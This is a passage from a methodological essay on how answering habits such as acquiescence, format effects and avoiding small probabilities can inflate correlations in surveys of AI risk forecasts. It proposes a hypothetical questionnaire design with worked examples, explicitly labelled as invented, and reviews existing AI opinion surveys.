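The adjustment is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 respondents, a marker correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.34. Across that interval, the adjusted figure ranges from 0.48 down to 0.17, even if the 0.45 is exact.

According to criteria that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, researchers should choose a marker in advance, and it should resemble the other questions in content and format but be theoretically unrelated to them. These criteria are hard to meet in surveys of AI risk. A question about asteroid impacts has similar content, but a belief that civilisation is fragile could affect answers to both it and the AI questions. A question about mammals avoids that problem, but respondents may not be as reluctant to answer it with tiny numbers. A marker also can't detect a tendency to make related answers consistent, because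 it is unrelated to the other questions.

### A general level for each person

Analysts can also fit a model with a random intercept for each person, which raises or lowers all of that person's answers by the same amount. They estimate the intercepts from the data and then look at the correlations that remain.

The main difficulty is that a high general level can come from either habit or belief. If all the questions are worded in the same direction, the model can't separate the two, and removing the general level may remove the worldview the analyst wants to study.

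A cruder version, which subtracts each person's average from their answers, shows how much information this can remove. If answers to five questions have equal variances and all correlate at 0.50, subtracting the averages changes every correlation to −0.25. If the answers were uncorrelated, the result is also −0.25.

The model is more useful when a questionnaire contains statements worded in opposite directions, because it can then separate acquiescence from belief. Field's nine statements about AI would suit it, but a set of questions that all ask for the probability of a disaster would not.

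Subtracting each person's average also makes sense when researchers survey the same people repeatedly and want to know how their answers change together. Podsakoff and colleagues note that this removes stable differences between people, including response styles, but not passing moods. In a repeated AI survey, researchers could use it to test whether a person's risk estimate rises when they come to expect AI sooner, but not to explain why some people consistently give higher estimates than others.

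A more flexible model adds an unmeasured method factor that can affect some questions more than others. Richardson and colleagues (2009) tested this technique on simulated data in which they knew whether method variance was present. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, it was right only about 41% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Chin and colleagues (2012) tested another version and found that it could neither detect nor correct the bias. Spector and colleagues found that using one factor to represent several biases can produce more error than making no correction.

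Podsakoff and colleagues prefer to measure a specific habit directly and then control for it. The psychologist David Chan told Brannick's panel that several studies using this approach had found biases, such as a tendency to rate likeable people highly, that hardly changed the relationships being studied. But the analyst has to decide what counts as bias. Conway gives the example of negative emotion in research on stress at work. Some researchers treat it as bias, but it may be part of what makes a job stressful. Analysts of AI risk surveys face the same problem with general pessimism.

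### Why AI forecasts may differ

The 1.6 to 2.5 range for measures supplied by the same person could greatly overstate the bias in AI forecasts, because surveys of AI experts are often meant to reveal the experts' own beliefs. Workplace studies use ratings to learn about the manager being rated. People who believe that charismatic leaders are effective may rate a charismatic manager as effective without good evidence, which inflates the correlation between charisma and effectiveness. But if an AI expert thinks that early AI is more dangerous and answers accordingly, the resulting correlation is a finding about how that expert reasons. It would be a bias only if the expert did not already hold that view and made the answers fit together while filling in the survey.

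Expertise may also reduce the bias. Podsakoff and colleagues expect more bias when people have little experience with a subject or little motivation to answer accurately. AI researchers and superforecasters should have more of both than the average respondent. However, their review also lists abstract and ambiguous questions as a cause of bias, and "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" is abstract even for an expert.

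Asking for probabilities instead of ratings could make the bias larger. A five-point scale limits how far a response style can move an answer, but two people who both write tiny probabilities can still differ by a factor of a million. Extreme responding also creates more correlation between extinction forecasts, which are usually far below 50%, than between ratings that average near the midpoint of their scale.

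The workplace figures also describe ordinary correlations between scores, and many of those scores combine several questions. AI surveys often ask only one question about each danger, so their answers may contain more random error. The same answering habit could account for very different shares of the variation in percentages and in log-odds, and the workplace figures don't indicate what share to expect on either scale.

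## A questionnaire that could separate answering habits from beliefs

Estimates from workplace research vary too widely to correct a survey of AI forecasts, so researchers would have to measure answering habits in the survey itself. The hypothetical design below does this for three beliefs: when human-level AI will arrive, whether it will be misaligned (pursue goals its developers did not intend), and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody appears to have run such a survey, and the correlations in the worked examples are invented.

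### Three questions in three formats

In percentages, the questions would be:

- What is the chance that, by 2040, machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- If such machines exist, what is the chance that they will pursue goals their developers did not intend?
- What is the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity?

The timing question asks for a probability instead of a year so that all three questions can use the same formats. The misalignment question tells people to assume that the machines exist, because otherwise anyone who doubted they would exist would have to give a low answer. The catastrophe question, like AI Impacts' extinction questions, doesn't tell people to assume this.

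Each question also has an odds version ("a 1-in-X chance") and a ranking version, in which people rank the outcome by likelihood against five others. Catastrophe from AI goes in a list with pandemics, nuclear war and other possible causes of mass death. Human-level AI goes in a list of technical milestones, such as a crewed landing on Mars. Misalignment goes in a list with other possible results of human-level AI, such as mass unemployment. Because the lists are separate, ranking one AI outcome high doesn't push another one down.

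The survey software randomly assigns a format to each question for each person, so a third of respondents answer any given pair of questions in the same format. A month later, everyone answers the three questions again in newly assigned formats. Some people will get the same format twice, which lets the analyst separate the effect of changing the format from the effect of waiting a month.

In a full multitrait–multimethod design, everybody would answer every question in every format. The European Social Survey (2023) notes that researchers usually recommend three questions and three methods, so each person gives nine answers. It also describes a proposal by Saris, Satorra and Coenders to randomly assign people to groups that each see only some of the versions. This shortens the questionnaire and leaves people less to remember from one version to the next.

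Half of the percentage questions ask for the chance that the outcome will *not* happen. Wording the odds questions this way would be awkward, since a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe is about "1 in 1.05". Each session also includes four unlikely events that serve as marker items and two events that most people consider likely, such as an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more somewhere in the world within five years.

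| Feature | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random formats | Habits tied to one format, such as writing 5% to mean "unlikely" | Habits that carry over to other formats |
| Ranking | Giving high numbers, or 50%, to everything | Real differences in how dangerous people think the world is |
| Reversed outcomes | Leaning towards whatever the question proposes | Defaulting to 50% |
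| Likely events | Stretching or shrinking log-odds | Avoiding tiny numbers but not large ones |
| Marker items | Habits that affect all forecasts | Making related answers fit together |
| Later session | Passing moods, and efforts to be consistent | Lasting response styles |

### Working out the correlation

The analyst converts the percentages and odds to log-odds, subtracting the reversed answers from 100% first, and then calculates a separate correlation for each combination of formats. Pooling the formats would create a correlation by itself, as pooling the two framings does in AI Impacts' survey. The analyst then averages the correlations for people who had the same format on both questions, and does the same for people who had different formats. Suppose the averages are:

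| | Same format | Different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One belief, asked twice | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The shared format adds 0.15 in both rows. It is tempting to conclude that the true correlation between the two beliefs is 0.35, but that is too low. Even two answers about one belief correlate at only 0.70 across formats, because each answer also contains random error and a habit specific to its format. The standard correction is:

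*true r = r between the two beliefs across formats / √(r of belief x across formats × r of belief y across formats)*

If measures of the same belief correlate at 0.70 across formats, correcting the 0.35 correlation between the two beliefs for measurement error gives 0.35/0.70 = 0.50. An ordinary survey with one format would have found the correct figure by luck, because the shared format raised the correlation as much as measurement error lowered it. A lower correlation across formats therefore does not by itself show that the link between the beliefs was spurious.

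Other results would lead to different conclusions. In every row of the next table, the two beliefs correlate at 0.50 in the same format:

| Two beliefs, different formats | One belief, two formats | Added by the shared format | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the second row, belief accounts for 70% of the variation in each answer and format for 30%, leaving none for random error. So if answers about the same belief correlate at 0.70 across formats, and answers about two different beliefs correlate at 0.50 within a format, the true correlation between the two beliefs is at least 0.29.

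That limit holds only if answering habits don't carry over from one format to another. Someone who avoids tiny probabilities may do so in both percentages and odds, which would raise the correlations across formats too. If such a habit adds 0.35 to all of them, it accounts for the whole 0.35 correlation between timing and catastrophe, and the true correlation is zero. Comparing formats can't rule this out, so the survey also needs marker items.

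### Choosing marker items

Suppose a marker item in one format correlates at 0.10 with AI forecasts in another. If the answering habit behind this correlation affects all the questions equally, the analyst can subtract 0.10 from both figures in the division, which gives an estimated true correlation of (0.35 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or about 0.42. Unlike the usual marker adjustment, this calculation also allows for random error.

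Ready-made markers exist for agreement scales. In *Does Your Data Suffer from Common Method Variance?* (2022), Miller and Simmering describe one that measures people's attitude to the colour blue, and *Effective and adaptable* reports four studies of a shorter version. It might suit a survey like Field's. But people's ratings of statements about a colour are probably a poor guide to whether they would write 0.1% or 1% for a disaster, so a survey of forecasts needs other forecasts as markers.

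The main objection to marker items is that they may pick up real pessimism. A person who expects volcanic eruptions, crop failures and AI catastrophes may have a gloomy view of the world and no unusual answering habits. Subtracting the marker's correlation would then remove part of the belief researchers want to study. Leonard, Simmering and Wall acknowledge in *A metacognitive approach to understanding what marker variables measure* that it is still unclear what markers measure and why they work.

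One solution is to ask about two kinds of unlikely event, unwelcome and welcome. The unwelcome event might be a volcanic eruption that destroys a European city within ten years, and the welcome one might be the discovery of a living Tasmanian tiger, which is believed extinct. Pessimism should raise estimates for the eruption and lower them for the tiger, while a reluctance to write small numbers should raise both. If AI catastrophe forecasts correlate at 0.15 with the eruption estimates and 0.05 with the tiger estimates, the average, 0.10, is the part due to habit, and half the difference, 0.05, is the part due to pessimism. An analyst who used only the eruption would subtract 0.15 and estimate the true correlation at 0.36 instead of 0.42.

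This still wouldn't identify people who sincerely believe that the world is full of surprises, since they would give high answers to both. The other two markers should therefore be rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, because estimates of these should depend much less on a person's outlook. The analyst should also keep likely and unlikely events separate. Stretching pushes their correlations with catastrophe forecasts in opposite directions, so averaging the correlations could hide a strong habit.

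Researchers should name their markers before they collect data. With 100 respondents, the highest of five correlations with unrelated markers would average about 0.12 by chance, so an analyst who chose a marker after seeing the correlations could easily find an answering habit that wasn't there. Simmering, Fuller and colleagues (2015), in *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation*, reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used markers and found that authors gave too little information about how they had chosen and used the markers.

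### Evidence on separating questions

Most of the evidence on asking questions at different times comes from workplace research. Podsakoff and colleagues collected 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses and compared measures taken at the same time with measures taken at different times. On average, the same-time correlations were 0.94 to 1.44 times as high, depending on whether the measures concerned good or bad things. The ratio was 1.44 when both measures concerned bad things, as questions about misalignment and catastrophe do. At that ratio, asking the questions at different times would lower a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.35. But individual ratios varied widely, and the middle 60% of those for bad things ran from 0.79 to 1.47.

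According to the same review, a gap of three weeks to a month lowers correlations appreciably, but a gap of an hour does not. In an unpublished experiment, Rubenstein and colleagues instead put a distracting task in the middle of a survey and checked whether it lowered each of 39 correlations as much as a two-week gap or a different source of data would. A five-minute task did so for none of them, a seven-and-a-half-minute task for 20, and a ten-minute task for only 12. There is no obvious reason for a longer distraction to work less well, so this may be partly chance.

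Podsakoff and colleagues say it is unclear whether a delay helps with response styles. The year-long study by Weijters and colleagues suggests that it helps little, because people's styles largely persisted. But some method effects may fade. Cernat and Oberski (2023), in *Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach*, followed a British panel over three waves. They found that people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers was very stable, while the effects of the response scale were not. A later session is therefore most useful for removing the effects of moods and attempts to be consistent. People who habitually avoid small numbers will probably avoid them again a month later.

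The delay can also make the estimated true correlation too high. If the 0.35 comes from answers on the same day and the 0.70 from answers a month apart, anyone who changes their mind in the meantime lowers only the 0.70, the divisor. Both figures should come from answers in different sessions. This matters particularly for AI, because a month's news can change forecasts.

Spacing questions within a session helps too. In Weijters and colleagues' experiment on question order, related questions worded in the same direction correlated at 0.62 when they were next to each other and 0.35 when they were at least six places apart. Questions worded in opposite directions correlated at −0.06 when they were adjacent and −0.26 when they were apart. The markers and the likely events can go between the AI questions.

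The evidence on changing formats is weaker. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which correlations between two workplace measures were 39% larger when both used the same number of scale points. It found no such effect for the type of scale, such as agreement or frequency, and later results were mixed. Researchers in another experiment both put unrelated questions between the measures and changed the response formats. The explained share of the variation in job satisfaction fell by 31%, but nobody can tell which change was responsible. In *Manipulating common method variance via experimental conditions*, Wall, Simmering and colleagues (2022) found that neither method variance nor the usual remedies significantly altered the results, although they think the question needs more research.

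None of these experiments compared percentages with odds. Switching between those two formats moved the public's median estimate of extinction risk by almost six powers of ten, so it could affect correlations much more than replacing a five-point scale with a seven-point one.

### How many people it would take

Suppose one group answers two questions in the same format and a separate group answers them in different formats. To have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.35, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 467 people in each group. The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which turns 0.50 into 0.5493 and 0.35 into 0.3654:

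*n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / (0.5493 − 0.3654)² + 3 ≈ 467*

The total rises from 934 to about 1,070 if the software draws formats as described above, because only a third of respondents get the same format for a given pair of questions. Most expert panels are much smaller. Field's 111 respondents, divided equally, would have given about a 16% chance of detecting the difference, and the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about 22%. AI Impacts, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023, could run the full design.

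The estimate of the true correlation would also be imprecise. If 467 people answer in different formats and the observed correlation is 0.35, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.38 to 0.61, even if the 0.70 is exact. With 100 people, it runs from 0.24 to 0.73.

A small panel could do much better by measuring both correlations in the same people. Everyone would give a timing forecast in percentages and a catastrophe forecast in both percentages and odds. The timing answers should then correlate at 0.50 with the catastrophe answers given in percentages and at 0.35 with those given in odds. Much of the chance error affects both correlations equally and cancels out when they are compared, so about 166 people would be enough. However, anyone who remembers writing 5% can convert it to 1 in 20, which would hide the effect of the format.

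Cernat and Oberski faced similar problems in an earlier study of attitudes to immigration in Britain, *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*. They wrote each of six questions in eight ways, varying whether the statement was positive or negative, whether "agree" or "disagree" came first, and whether the scale had 2 points or 11. Each person answered two of the eight versions, one at the start of the survey and one at the end, on average 30 minutes apart. Only about 70 of the 2,314 participants answered any particular pair of versions, so the researchers had to fit one model to all the pairs at once. A design with three formats, reversals and several markers would need the same approach.

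Their results also suggest that format deserves at least as much attention as acquiescence. The 11-point scale produced more shared variance (0.87) than acquiescence did (0.42), although random error was larger than either.

### Costs

The most obvious drawback of this design is that it can confuse people. To avoid confusion, AI Impacts gives each respondent only one way of answering questions about dates. People who switch between percentages and odds may type 1,000 when they mean 1 in 1,000, or forget that a larger X in "1 in X" means a smaller risk. A practice question about a coin toss would catch some of these mistakes. Podsakoff and colleagues cite evidence that warning people about negatively worded questions reduces careless answers, and warning them about changes of format might do the same. They also describe an experiment in which people found a questionnaire more tiring and frustrating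 when it mixed questions on different subjects, as this design does to keep the AI questions apart.

The survey would also be longer. Each respondent would answer nine questions in each of two sessions, 18 in total instead of three, and some would not return for the second session. A split questionnaire, described in GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter*, could save time by giving everybody a core set of questions and a random selection of the rest. The core would have to include the three AI questions, because researchers can't directly calculate a correlation between two questions that nobody answered together. Different respondents could get different markers, since each marker only has to be compared with the AI questions.

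New formats also make it harder to compare results with earlier waves. If a survey has asked for percentages since 2016 and then switches to odds, researchers can't tell whether a lower average reflects a change of opinion or the new format. They could keep the old questionnaire for a random half of the sample and give the new design to the other half. At the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,389 people would get the new design, which needs 1,070. With a panel of 200, researchers would have to choose between measuring trends and measuring answering habits.

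### AI surveys that already use some of these features

In *Academics and Generative AI*, Yamamoto Ravenor (2025) surveyed 214 academics with indirect questions, partly to reduce acquiescence. The survey combined answers about how much people edited AI output, what percentage AI contributed to their work, and whether it could challenge established disciplines, instead of asking directly whether AI was necessary. Answer formats included numbers, percentages and choices from a list. The survey didn't ask a comparison group the direct questions, so it can't show whether the indirect ones reduced bias. Indirect questions about catastrophe would also be hard to interpret. For example, how people would divide a research budget between AI and pandemics depends on both how likely they think each disaster is and how much they think funding can achieve.

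Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and asked them to choose one from each pair and rate both from 1 to 7. In both the choices and the ratings, people preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. A habit of agreeing can't explain the choices, because respondents had to pick one proposal over the other. But it could have raised the ratings, which averaged above the midpoint even for the less popular kinds of proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret these averages as broad support for regulation, which may be right, but the choices can't confirm it.

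They also asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, with risk at the high end of the scale, and how predictable its consequences were, with "very unpredictable" at the low end. Someone who always picks high numbers would therefore call AI risky but predictable, which weakens any correlation between seeing AI as risky and seeing it as unpredictable. A positive correlation would be more convincing than if high numbers had meant both "risky" and "unpredictable".

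Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) combines random forms with reversed scales. A random half of the panel judged AI's effect on subjects such as medical care and elections, and the other half judged its effect on subjects such as the arts and the environment. This shortened the survey, but nobody gave an opinion on both medical care and the arts. Everyone rated how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans, to make them happier and to make them more productive. If people who rated harm as likely also rated happiness as likely, they might have a habit of choosing "extremely likely" or might believe AI will be powerful.

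Pew listed the options for these questions from "extremely likely" down to "not at all likely" for some people and in reverse for others. Each person then saw the options for the questions about their concern over AI in the same direction, either high to low or low to high. Someone who tends to pick options near the top of a list would therefore seem both very concerned and convinced that AI will cause harm, or neither, depending on the order they saw. Reversing the scales this way balances the averages but leaves the correlation that the habit creates. If Pew randomized the order separately for each set of questions, the habit would push the two answers in the same direction for half of the respondents and in opposite directions for the other half, so its effects on the correlation would cancel out. However, some people might not notice that the scale had changed direction.
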